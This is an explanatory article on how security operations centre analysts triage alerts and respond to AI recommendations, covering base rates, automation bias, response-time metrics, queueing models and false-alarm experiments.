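# How security analysts respond to AI recommendations under time pressure

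## Security operations centres and the recommendations AI gives them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for attacks and starts the response when it finds one. Some organisations staff their own SOC, and others pay a managed security provider that watches many customers at once. Much of the daily work is handling alerts, which are automated notices that some activity matches a rule or looks abnormal. An analyst first triages each alert, deciding whether to dismiss it, investigate it or escalate it to someone more senior. The number of alerts makes triage hard. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts the load on an enterprise at more than 3,000 alerts a day, with nearly half going uninvestigated in many organisations.

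AI systems now contribute to that decision. An AI recommendation is any AI output meant to guide the analyst, whether a number or a plan for shutting an intruder out. An analyst can respond to one quickly because the evidence is clear or because agreeing is easier than checking it, and response time alone doesn't show which.

### People and tools

Most descriptions divide analysts into three tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) assigns initial triage to Tier 1, incident investigation to Tier 2, and forensic work and hunting for intruders that no alert has caught to Tier 3. But no two of the world's thousands of SOCs are organised in quite the same way, according to MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022). *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues,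 2025) reports that at eSentire, a company that monitors customers' systems around the clock, first-tier analysts also look up the reputation of internet addresses, document incidents and tune alert rules that trigger too often.

The tools come in layers, starting with the sensors closest to the activity. These are endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on laptops and servers, intrusion detection systems on the network, and the logs of the service that checks passwords. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers the logs from these sources, converts them to a common format and applies rules to them. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform can then carry out response steps automatically. A "playbook" can mean either a written procedure that analysts follow or a sequence of steps that a SOAR platform runs.

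### The path of one alert

When an employee's account logs in from Miami and London 54 minutes apart, it triggers an alert that analysts call "impossible travel". Roden and Layman (2020) use this example in *Cry Wolf*, for which they built 73 such alerts, 30 true and 43 false, based on patterns in real alerts at the University of North Carolina, Wilmington.

The login service records each login with its time, network address and device, and the SIEM collects the records. A rule then connects them. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*, a published rule for Microsoft's login service, runs every 30 minutes and searches the previous 90 minutes. It looks for successful logins by one user from places at least 500 km apart that imply travel at 800 km/h or more. Miami and London are about 7,100 km apart, so the implied speed is close to 8,000 km/h and the rule fires. The alert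 enters the queue with high severity and a risk score of 73.

A first-tier analyst opens the alert. Elastic's guide to the rule suggests comparing both logins with the user's normal networks and devices, and finding out who owns each network address. A rented server is a bad sign, because ordinary staff seldom log in through one. The analyst also looks at what the account did next, since an intruder often registers a new authentication method or grants an application access to the account to keep access after a password reset. Each of these checks requires another query. Finally, the analyst can ask the user, which means waiting for a reply.

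Here the explanation is in the provider field. The Miami logins came through a mobile carrier, and a phone abroad may connect through its home network first. The user is in London with an American phone, and the analyst closes the alert. Another pair in the same dataset looks similar and deserves the opposite treatment: Seattle and Moscow, 1.75 hours apart, both through ordinary fixed-line providers, which suggests a person physically present at each end. That one the analyst should escalate. (Elastic's rule would never raise it, since 105 minutes does not fit in a 90-minute search. Every rule draws a line of this kind somewhere.)

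After escalation, a more senior analyst confirms the intrusion and contains it. For a stolen account, this means revoking its login sessions, resetting the password and removing any access the intruder added. Some teams are not allowed to contain intrusions themselves. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners in seven SOCs for *99% False Positives*. A lead analyst at a managed provider said the team could only notify customers and had no authority to shut down communications.

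Escalation does not guarantee a response either. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool caught the malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, but nobody there acted. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

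The Miami–London alert, which Roden and Layman label a false alarm, is strictly a benign trigger, because the logins did match the rule. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but concerns activity the organisation accepts, whereas a false alarm is raised when no security-relevant event took place. The distinction comes from the analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed. One of them put the share of false positives at 99%, and the researchers concluded that most of these were benign triggers. A typical case is a rule that correctly detects outdated versions of Java in companies that knowingly run them. A more accurate detector would not remove those alerts, because recognising them as benign requires knowledge of the company.

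The base rate, the share of cases in a queue that are malicious, depends heavily on which queue one counts. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement in one large SOC that linked about 0.01% of daily alerts to real attacks. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, two respondents counted only the alerts they had processed. One reported 1 real threat in 100 alerts, and the other reported 50 in 200.

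Two further measures, recall and precision, apply to both humans and machines that flag cases. Recall is the share of malicious cases that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious. The first column below uses counts from *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of an AI agent that investigates incidents. The agent missed 14 of 475 true incidents and wrongly flagged 85 of 319 other cases. The second column applies the same error rates to 10,000 alerts, 100 of which are malicious.

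| | SIR-Bench test | Queue with 1% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, flagged | 461 | 97 |
| Malicious, missed | 14 | 3 |
| Not malicious, flagged | 85 | 2,638 |
| Not malicious, dismissed | 234 | 7,262 |
| Recall | 97% | 97% |
| Precision | 84% | 3.5% |

The agent has the same error rates in both columns. In the test, where 60% of cases were real incidents, a "malicious" verdict was usually correct, but in the second queue about 96 of every 100 such verdicts would be wrong. The second column is an illustration, since an agent's error rates may well change with the mix of alerts. But it shows why a buyer can learn little from a vendor's accuracy figure without knowing the base rate behind it.

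### What the AI hands over

AI output ranges from a hint to a completed act. The kinds below run roughly in order of how much the machine decides.

Of the recommendations AI gives, a risk score leaves the analyst with the most to decide. Elastic's score of 73 is a fixed value attached to the rule. Microsoft's detector for "atypical travel" adapts more to the individual case, since it considers the user's past behaviour and ignores obvious false positives, such as those caused by VPNs, services that route a user's traffic through another location. With either system, the analyst has to know what a high score means in practice and still has to do the whole investigation.

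A ranked queue uses such scores to set the order of work. In a SOC that never reaches the end of its queue, ranking an alert low effectively dismisses it without a human decision, so somebody has to check a sample of the low-ranked alerts from time to time.

An analyst who puts questions to an AI has more control than one who is given a ranked queue, in that the analyst chooses what to ask, but the AI's answer about the case may be false. Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly wanted help reading low-level data, such as an unfamiliar command, or polishing their technical writing, and they kept the decision on the alert for themselves. They had little choice about some of this, because the model had no connection to the company's internal systems. An analyst who gets an explanation of a command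 must judge whether it is correct, and then what it implies for the alert.

Some AI recommendations are verdicts that something is malicious or harmless, with reasons. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), a Microsoft experiment, covers verdicts of this kind on emails, including harmless emails labelled malicious and malicious ones labelled harmless. Given a verdict, the analyst has to check an answer rather than find one, which can be much faster if the reasons point to evidence the analyst can open.

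When AI drafts an incident report, its verdict reaches a senior analyst or a customer who may never look at the logs. Whoever signs the report has to check its statements and notice what it leaves out. Omissions are harder to catch, because a report can read fluently even when it omits a login.

When the AI proposes an action, such as "revoke this user's sessions", the analyst must decide whether the diagnosis is right and also whether the action is worth the disruption it would cause if the diagnosis is wrong. If the analyst wrongly approves the action against the employee in London, the employee loses access to work in the middle of a trip. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) places this arrangement at Level 2 on a scale from 0 (manual) to 4 (fully autonomous). At Level 2, the system prepares the response and waits for explicit approval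 of critical steps.

At Level 3 the system acts alone on defined tasks and calls an analyst only in exceptional cases. The analyst supervises, reviewing actions afterwards and reversing the bad ones. Wrongly locking an account or isolating a server at least produces a complaint, but wrongly closing an alert is harder to notice. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that closed alerts itself, using up to 25 events behind each alert plus details such as the user's role and normal hours. False positives fell from 32.7 a day to about three. The model also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included part of an attack, and 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks disappeared entirely from the analysts' queue. These were two-day runs with few attacks, so the exact proportions deserve little weight. It matters more that the errors hid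 attacks, because analysts do not review alerts that have left their queue.

### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of searching for evidence oneself. One form is acting on wrong advice, as when an AI system wrongly attributes the Seattle–Moscow logins to a VPN and the analyst closes the alert without checking the provider field. The other is missing what the system did not flag. Elastic's rule raises no alert for those same logins, and an analyst who assumes an empty queue means nothing is wrong will not look for them. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian government's cyber security site, describes this as a significant risk when rules are not sensitive enough, because security teams may come to depend on the platform's alerts.

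In a particular case, over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or redoing output that is right. Under-reliance usually wastes time, but an analyst who overrules a correct "malicious" verdict also lets an intruder stay. Approving a correct verdict without checking it is neither. An analyst can do this for weeks without making a mistake, and the habit becomes visible only when a verdict is wrong.

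How often analysts are right to doubt the AI depends on its verdict. In the second column of the table, they are nearly always right to doubt a "malicious" verdict. But a dismissal is wrong only about once in 2,400 cases, so an analyst would have to check about 7,200 dismissals to find three attacks, and would have good reason to stop checking. An instruction to "trust the AI less" would make little sense in that queue unless it distinguished between the two verdicts.

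### How fast intruders move

Analysts can't check everything because attackers move quickly. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first system accessed to others. After breakout, defenders have several machines to clean instead of one. The average breakout time for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 in 2024 and 98 in 2021. (The company describes the latest change as a 65% increase in speed, which is the same as 40% less time.) The fastest case took 27 seconds.

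CrowdStrike sells fast automated defence and draws on the intrusions it observes, so its figure does not come from a neutral sample of all attacks. However, its competitor ReliaQuest (2026) reports a similar average of 34 minutes, and a fastest time of four minutes. Some intruders do not need a second machine. In August CrowdStrike (2026) described a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Impossible-travel alerts are designed to catch this kind of attack.

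Other attacks are slow. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the median time an intruder stays undetected rose from 11 days to 14 in its 2025 cases, largely because of espionage and North Koreans working under cover as IT staff. Ten more minutes of checking makes no difference in such cases. But analysts may not be able to tell from the first alert which sort of attack has begun. Many criminal groups now specialise in gaining access and passing it to others, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the median time to that hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, against more than eight hours in 2022. An alert that looks minor can therefore be the start of a ransomware attack.

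The analyst has less than the average breakout time of 29 minutes to respond, because some of it passes before the alert appears. Response delay, the time from an alert or recommendation appearing to the analyst's decision on it, leaves out this earlier period. Elastic's rule runs every half hour, so an intruder who logs in just after one run can have the full 29 minutes before the alert exists.

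## Measuring where response time goes

Once the alert exists, the SOC can measure the rest of the delay. A single total is of little use, though, because it doesn't show whether the team needs another analyst, a faster AI or evidence that is easier to check.

### The parts of the delay

Suppose an impossible-travel alert appears at 09:00 in a SOC whose analysts use an AI assistant. The times below are fictional.

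| Part | Time | Minutes | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the queue | 09:00–09:22 | 22 | An analyst claims the alert |
| Opening the case | 09:22–09:23 | 1 | The analyst asks the AI to investigate |
| Waiting for the AI | 09:23–09:26 | 3 | The AI's answer appears |
| Verification | 09:26–09:30 | 4 | The analyst has checked the answer |
| Gathering more evidence | 09:30–09:33 | 3 | The last query returns |
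| Deciding | 09:33–09:34 | 1 | The analyst records a verdict |
| Writing up | 09:34–09:39 | 5 | The analyst closes the ticket |

Response delay here is 34 minutes, including 22 minutes in the queue. An AI that answered twice as fast would save a minute and a half. Handling time, from opening the case to closing the ticket, is 17 minutes. It includes the write-up, which isn't part of this alert's response delay because it comes after the decision. The write-up does, however, keep the analyst from starting on the next alert.

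When analysts work by hand, gathering evidence takes much of the handling time. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a university SOC where analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting for results. Judging the alert took a small fraction of the time.

Hard figures for each part are scarce. When Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of AI in SOCs in *From Hype to ROI*, they found no industry estimates of analyst effort by task. They drew on their own experience to assign 20% of that effort to triage, 50% to analysis and 30% to documentation.

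To see where response time goes, a security operations center (SOC) has to time its own work. The ticketing system can record when an alert arrived and when an analyst closed it, and the AI tool can log when it started and finished. Verification is harder to time because checking and deciding happen largely in the analyst's head. The best available substitute is to log when the AI's answer appears, when the analyst opens a piece of evidence or runs a query, and when the analyst records a verdict. A verdict five seconds after the answer leaves no time for checking, but a 20-minute gap doesn't prove that the analyst checked, since they may have been away from their desk.

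Verification time is worth measuring because it seems to be growing. Swimlane, a security vendor, surveyed 500 security operations staff at organisations that already use AI. Analysts said they now spent more of their day reviewing AI output, according to Help Net Security's *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (2026).

### What the usual averages leave out

SOCs commonly report two averages. Mean time to acknowledge (MTTA) runs from the alert until someone picks it up, which is 22 minutes in the example. Mean time to resolve (MTTR) runs from detection until the incident is over. In the example, that is 39 minutes if the alert is harmless, but for a real intrusion it also includes containment and repair, some of which other teams do.

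Time to acknowledge measures only the wait in the queue, so it leaves out every stage where an AI recommendation could help or hinder. Time to resolve includes all the stages but combines them into one figure. If verification went from four minutes to eight while the queue wait happened to fall by ten, the average would improve, hiding the extra checking.

AI can also make time to acknowledge almost meaningless. Dropzone AI, which sells AI for SOCs, defines it as ending when "a human or agent" picks up the alert. A software agent can do that within seconds, so the average falls to nearly zero even if the analyst still reaches the alert 22 minutes later. A SOC with such an agent needs to record both when the agent picks up the alert and when the analyst does.

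The same label can refer to different intervals in different sources. Splunk's *SOC Metrics*, Contrast Security's *Metrics That Actually Matter* and SOC-CMM, a framework for assessing SOCs, all use some of the labels for quite different intervals than Dropzone AI does. Casoria and colleagues take their definitions from SOC-CMM.

| Average | Interval at Dropzone AI | Interval elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
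| Time to detect | First malicious event to alert | Contrast Security: alert to an analyst opening it |
| Time to investigate | Pick-up to verdict and response plan | Splunk: detection to the start of the investigation |
| Time to respond | Alert or detection to completed response | SOC-CMM: identifying the incident to handing it over for response |

Two of these vendors' "times to investigate" do not overlap, because one stops where the other starts. MTTR is also ambiguous, since the R can stand for respond, resolve or remediate. Comparing two products or two SOCs therefore requires knowing which events start and stop the clock.

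SOC-CMM's separate averages for pick-up and analysis time are the closest to what is needed to evaluate AI advice, because together they cover the period from the alert to the end of the analysis. The analysis average still has to be split further to show how much time analysts spend waiting for the AI and checking its answer.

### When AI help saves time

AI help saves time on a case only if

*AI waiting time + verification time + (chance of redoing the work × manual time) < manual time.*

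*After the Breach* (Rao, 2024) gives 15 minutes as an example of an analyst's time budget for one alert. Suppose a case takes that long by hand. If the AI takes 3 minutes, checking takes 4, and the analyst has to redo one case in ten, the average is 3 + 4 + 0.1 × 15 = 8.5 minutes, 6.5 minutes less than by hand. If checking takes 8 minutes and the analyst redoes half the cases, the average is 3 + 8 + 0.5 × 15 = 18.5 minutes, and the analyst would be faster without the AI.

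Most of that loss comes from the redone work. If checking took 8 minutes but only one case in ten had to be redone, the average would be 12.5 minutes, which is still a gain. But slow checking leaves less room for error. An analyst who checks in 4 minutes can redo up to 53% of cases before the gain disappears, compared with 27% for one who needs 8 minutes.

The rule also explains why the same assistant can help with one kind of alert and hinder with another. If waiting and checking take 7 minutes and there is a 10% chance of having to redo the work, the assistant saves time only on cases that take more than about 7.8 minutes by hand. An analyst who can dismiss a familiar alert in five minutes is better off doing so without the assistant.

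Casoria and colleagues' model leads to the same rule by another route. They use a "speed ratio", the time a task takes with AI as a fraction of the manual time, including prompting and checking. In their cautious case, the analyst discovers a wrong answer only at the end and then does the whole task by hand. Dividing everything by the manual time gives

*speed ratio + (1 − accuracy) < 1,*

which simplifies to accuracy being greater than the speed ratio. An AI that cuts a task to 75% of its manual time must therefore be right more than 75% of the time to save anything. The researchers chose 0.75 because studies in security operations had reported savings of 22% to 30%. At that ratio, a model that is right 92% of the time brings the 15-minute case down to about 12.5 minutes, while one that is right 58% of the time pushes it up to about 17.6. These accuracies come from benchmarks made up mainly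 of multiple-choice questions, so they are a poor guide to triage, but the threshold doesn't depend on them.

The rule counts only the errors that analysts catch. An analyst who accepted every answer unread would spend 3 minutes on each case and never redo any work. They would appear to save 12 minutes per case but would pass on every mistake. Casoria and colleagues estimated the cost of missed errors separately. They assumed a fully automated SOC receiving 1,000 alerts a day and a breach cost of $10.22 million, the American average. Even their most accurate model would pay for itself only if its undetected errors led to a breach less often than about once in seven years.

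It also matters whether the rule measures the analyst's working time or the time until the alert is decided. If the analyst works on another alert during the AI's 3 minutes, those minutes take up little of the analyst's time but still delay the decision on this alert. If the AI starts work as soon as the alert enters the queue, its answer can be ready when the analyst opens the case, and the 3 minutes add to neither measure.

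### How handling time affects the queue

A small change in handling time can have a large effect on waiting. Consider one analyst who receives five alerts an hour at random moments. The standard formula for a queue with a single server is

*mean total time = 1 ÷ (alerts the analyst can handle per hour − alerts arriving per hour).*

Total time includes waiting and handling. An analyst who averages 10 minutes per alert can handle six an hour. If five arrive per hour on average, the mean total time is 1 ÷ (6 − 5), or one hour.

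| Mean handling time | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Mean total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 67% | 16 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 83% | 50 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 11.5 minutes | 96% | 264.5 minutes | 276 minutes |

Reducing handling time by two minutes cuts the mean total time from one hour to 24 minutes. Adding a minute and a half, perhaps because analysts now have to read an AI report as well as the logs, raises it to more than four and a half hours. If handling takes 12 minutes, the analyst has no spare time and the queue grows without limit. This analyst therefore could not keep up with the break-even example's 15 minutes of handling by hand, but at 8.5 minutes with AI, the mean total time would be about 29 minutes.

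The formula makes strong assumptions. Alerts arrive independently and at a steady rate, and the analyst takes them in order, never stops and handles every one. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones. The results are long-run averages, so they don't predict the delay on a given afternoon. At 11.5 minutes per alert, a queue that starts empty would take weeks of continuous work to settle at the 276-minute average.

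Kingman's equation, an approximation that drops the exponential assumption, shows how much variation matters:

*mean wait ≈ handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) × variability.*

Variability is 1 in the example above. If every alert took exactly 10 minutes, variability would fall to 0.5 and the mean wait would drop from 50 minutes to 25. In *How to Measure SOC Efficiency and Performance (Lessons from the Frontlines)*, Brigida (2025), who runs SOC operations at the security provider Expel, recommends using the equation to monitor capacity and warns that above roughly 70% utilisation work takes longer and decisions get much worse. The equation predicts only longer waits, so the rest of the warning comes from Brigida's experience as a practitioner.

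A large team can work much closer to full capacity than a single analyst can without long delays. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) models a SOC that receives 1,919 alerts an hour, can handle 1,920, and has an average delay of about one hour. The single-server formula gives an average delay of about 16 days for a lone analyst who receives five alerts an hour and is busy for the same share of the time.

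The same model also drops the assumption of a fixed working speed. Its analysts normally spend 80% of their time on alerts. When a backlog builds up, managers first use the remaining 20%, then help clear alerts themselves, and finally bring in on-call staff, an order of preference they described to the researchers. This extra effort shortens the queue, but if Brigida is right about overloaded analysts, slower work and mistakes will offset some of the gain.

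Alerts don't arrive steadily, so Expel's *Performance SOC metrics, part 1* treats arrival times as a separate measure from wait times. A daily average can look acceptable even when one bad hour each morning causes most of the delay. Many teams also handle severe alerts first, so the mean wait for the whole queue may not match the typical wait for either urgent or less urgent alerts.

Analysts don't get to every alert. In a Dropzone AI survey covered by ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, 55% of alerts were never investigated, and only 2% of organisations said they fully investigated every one. A SOC that can't keep up drops alerts, and its average closing time may then look excellent because the average leaves out tickets that nobody opens. Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, which shows this kind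 of overload.

### How time figures mislead

Ticket clocks usually keep running when the analyst stops working. In the university SOC, the median time from loading a ticket into the AI assistant to closing it was 11.5 minutes, but times ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days because the clock kept running through interruptions and overnight. A few tickets left open can make the mean misleading. If nine tickets take 10 minutes each and a tenth stays open for 16 hours, the mean is 105 minutes and the median is 10.

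The median describes the ordinary ticket better, but it would still be 10 minutes if the tenth ticket, which could be the attack, stayed open for a week. Intruders often move on to other machines within half an hour, so the share of alerts decided within a fixed limit, such as 15 minutes, is more informative than either average. Staffing calculations should use the mean of actual working time, excluding interruptions, because long cases take up analysts' time too.

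To know how much time AI saves, a SOC also needs to know how long the work takes without it, and often nobody has measured that. No system at the university recorded when an analyst started working on a ticket manually, so Banstola and colleagues had to compare logged times for AI-assisted work with analysts' estimates for manual work. The logged times included interruptions and the estimates did not, which biases the comparison against the AI, but the estimates may be too high or too low.

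Timing the same tickets by hand and with AI avoids guesswork, but the second attempt is faster because the researcher already knows the ticket. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes an earlier test at a university SOC in which the researchers worked eight tickets once each way, alternating the order. The paper reports a time saving of about 40%, though the total in its table falls from 105 minutes to 68, which is 36%. AI saved 56% on the tickets worked by hand first, but only 4% on those worked with AI first. First attempts alone averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10 with AI, which is a fairer comparison but leaves only four tickets for each method, and they are different tickets. The researchers had also built the tool they were testing.

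Average response time can rise when a SOC improves, even if it is measured correctly. If 80 of 100 alerts take 5 minutes each and the other 20 take 30, the mean is 10 minutes. If software then correctly handles the 80 quick ones, the analysts' mean triples to 30 minutes, while their total work falls by 40%. An analyst interviewed for *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018) made much the same point: better tools may produce alerts that need more time, and so score worse even though they make the organisation safer.

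Analysts can also close tickets faster by investigating less. In Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that measuring "time taken to close a ticket" encourages staff to dismiss alerts as false positives. An AI verdict makes this easier because the analyst no longer has to come up with a reason for the dismissal. ITPro's *The perfect SOC* describes a test by the American cybersecurity agency CISA in which a simulated attack set off an alert. The SOC closed it as a false positive because nobody could work out who owned the server, yet a report on closing times would count that ticket as finished work.

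Ranking individual analysts by investigation time can be just as misleading. Brigida found that Expel's best analyst took the longest to investigate incidents but was the fastest to identify threats, declaring incidents within 10 minutes from low-severity alerts.

Chismon would judge a SOC by whether it detects and responds to attacks in time. Real attacks should rarely get inside, as Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* notes, so there may be few cases to measure. Chismon therefore recommends simulated attacks, run either covertly or as exercises in which attackers and defenders cooperate. Managers can still count tickets to see how the week is going, but Chismon would leave those counts out of reports to the rest of the organisation and arguably keep them from the analysts too.

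Response times are safer to use alongside a measure of whether the decisions were right. Brigida suggests tracking how often someone later reverses an analyst's initial decision. Ndichu and colleagues propose comparing accuracy early and late in a shift, which could show whether analysts who speed up through the day are getting better at the work or just tired.

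## False alarms and alert fatigue

Analysts who work faster late in a shift may simply be reacting to a queue in which almost every alert they open proves harmless. A better detector may still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are very rare among the events it examines.

### Why accurate detectors flood analysts

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), explained the problem using an imaginary computer installation that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records are malicious.

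Suppose a detector screens 20 malicious records and about a million harmless ones, and flags 95% of the malicious records and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 19 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is about 1.9%. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all takes about 170 hours, a full day's work for 21 people, and would reveal at most two intrusions.

| Harmless records flagged | False alerts | True alerts | Precision | Checking time |
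|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% | 170 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 19 | 16% | 20 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 19 | 66% | 5 hours |

Catching every malicious record would add one true alert to each row and barely change the precision in the first row. The false-positive rate matters far more, because it applies to nearly a million harmless records.

Grouping related records reduces the work but not the proportion of false alerts. If the detector treats every ten records as one event, there are 100,000 events a day and two of them are malicious. At the same error rates, the detector raises about 102 alerts, which take 17 hours to check, and precision is still about 2%.

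The problem gets worse as networks grow, because traffic increases faster than intrusions do. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated the exercise for 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, a volume reported in 2011. If the detector wrongly flags 0.37% of network packets and each analyst checks 12 alerts an hour, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. This is a worst case, because it counts every flagged packet as a separate alert. But it shows that a detector with a false-positive rate well under 1%, which looks good in a research paper, can be useless in practice.

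Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Axelsson means the share of harmless events that the detector flags, which is 0.1% in the first row of the table. Others mean the share of alerts that are false, which is 98% in the same row. Anyone comparing two products needs to know which quantity each vendor has reported.

Axelsson doubted that people would keep responding to such a detector. He assumed that a security officer could tolerate up to about half of all alerts being false, and thought even that was generous. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on research in places such as power stations and paper mills. He expected that if too many alerts were false, the officer would learn to ignore every alert, even when there were few enough to check them all.

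### What the false positives are

One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of alarms were false positives and added that "we still have to look at them". Before interviewing analysts, the researchers surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Yet only six agreed that these systems were inadequate at detecting attacks, and seven disagreed.

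Benign triggers help explain the apparent contradiction, because an analyst can be tired of an alert without thinking the detector is wrong. One provider had a customer whose product name included the words "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use. Every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The provider couldn't switch the rule off, because it needed the rule to detect real attacks.

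Other benign triggers come from changes that nobody mentions to the SOC. One team traced a surge of unfamiliar network traffic to a newly installed security tool. An analyst treated a quiet Friday as suspicious before learning to check the customer's working week.

Some false alarms come from the detection rules. Interviewees said that rule authors write broad rules to keep up with fast-changing malware, and these rules also match a lot of ordinary activity. Analysts at managed providers then pass doubtful alerts on to customers, partly because they fear missing something and looking incompetent, so the customers have to deal with the false positives.

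The 99% figure is one person's estimate, and the researchers' conclusion that most false positives are benign triggers also rests on interviews. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues instead studied 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. The centre averaged 134,000 alerts a day until 2020 and 25,000 a day from December 2020. In the later period, an automatic system blocked the source of nearly half of the alerts.

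The researchers classified the 14 million alerts from the later period, checking each type of benign trigger with two of the centre's analysts.

| Kind of alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Benign trigger | 48.91% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 27.37% |
| Unknown reason | 23.72% |
| Successful attack | 0.01% |

This is the source of the 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite. Benign triggers made up almost half the alerts, and possibly more, since some of the unknown alerts may also have been benign. More than a third of the benign triggers came from outside security testers. But over a quarter of all alerts were real attacks that failed. Calling those false positives would be misleading, because the attacker may come back even though dismissing the alert was reasonable.

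Even the 0.01% figure overstates how visible the attacks were. Yang and colleagues could link 1,154 alerts to five successful attacks, but 1,101 of those alerts came from a single compromised database. An attacker who used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency set off one related alert among 24,921. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the four years apparently set off none, so checking every alert would not have found them. These figures cover only network alerts from one research centre with an unusually open network, so the proportions in a company's SOC could be quite different.

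### An experiment with more and fewer false alarms

The most direct evidence of how alerts affect the people who read them is an experiment that used the impossible-travel alerts from *Cry Wolf*. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) recruited 52 volunteers through a university's computing courses, mailing lists and IT security office. They excluded one who failed an attention check, leaving 51.

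Each participant played a junior analyst and decided whether to escalate each of 50 alerts. In one group of 25 people, half the alerts were false alarms. In the other group of 26 people, 43 alerts (86%) were false alarms. Participants had a written playbook with typical travel times and advice on mobile phones and VPNs. They had no time limit, and nobody told them how reliable the alarms were or whether their decisions were right.

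| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for the task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Median precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Median recall | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mean recall | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Mean share of decisions correct | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The differences in time and precision were statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not. Layman and Roden conclude that cutting false alarms to 50% would make analysts much more accurate. The precision result doesn't support that, because precision falls when true alarms become rarer, even if the analysts' skill stays the same.

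The group with 50% false alarms shows how large this effect should be. Its members escalated an average of 78% of true alarms and between 20% and 28% of false ones, depending on whether the second figure is calculated from their precision or their share of correct decisions. An equally skilled analyst who received seven true alarms and 43 false ones would escalate about 5.5 of the true alarms and between 8 and 12 of the false ones, for a precision between 0.31 and 0.40. The other group's median precision was 0.33 and its mean was 0.42, so the mix of alarms is enough to explain the drop in precision.

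One participant in the 86% group reported escalating many doubtful alarms to avoid missing a threat. Some individuals may have done this, but the group as a whole doesn't seem to have been more cautious than the other group. Its averages imply that it escalated about 23% of its false alarms, which is within the other group's range. Either way, about two in three escalations would be false, which adds work for the senior analysts who receive them.

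Participants who received more false alarms took 40% longer to work through the same number of alerts, averaging 21.4 seconds per alert instead of 15.6. Layman and Roden suggest that people may check more carefully when they find a system unreliable, or that they may see too few true alarms to learn what one looks like.

An earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, which Layman and Roden describe, supports the second explanation. The researchers trained one group on alerts of which 52% were real threats and another on alerts of which 12% were, then tested both on a set in which 32% were real. The group trained on more threats caught more threats in the test and raised fewer false alarms. Both groups took the same test, so its mix of alerts can't explain the difference.

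A third possibility is that false alarms take longer to judge. If everyone spent about 24 seconds on a false alarm and 7.5 on a true one, the mix of alarms alone would produce the whole slowdown. Layman and Roden say they have yet to compare the two. For a SOC, the practical result would be much the same, because analysts lose the time either way.

A slowdown of this size could matter a great deal in a busy queue. In the earlier example of one analyst who receives five alerts an hour, increasing the 8-minute handling time by 40% would raise the mean total time from 24 minutes to 2.8 hours. But this extrapolates far beyond the experiment, in which people spent seconds on each alert and had no queue.

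The sessions lasted about an hour, so they don't provide evidence of alert fatigue, which develops over long exposure. Participants got faster as they went on, which could mean they were learning or getting tired. The groups reported about the same workload, and if anything the one with more false alarms was slightly less frustrated.

### When attacks are very rare

The lack of a significant difference in recall is only mildly reassuring. With seven true alarms per person, one miss lowers recall by 14 percentage points, so a modest decline could easily have gone undetected. A base rate of 14% true alarms is also still very high for a SOC.

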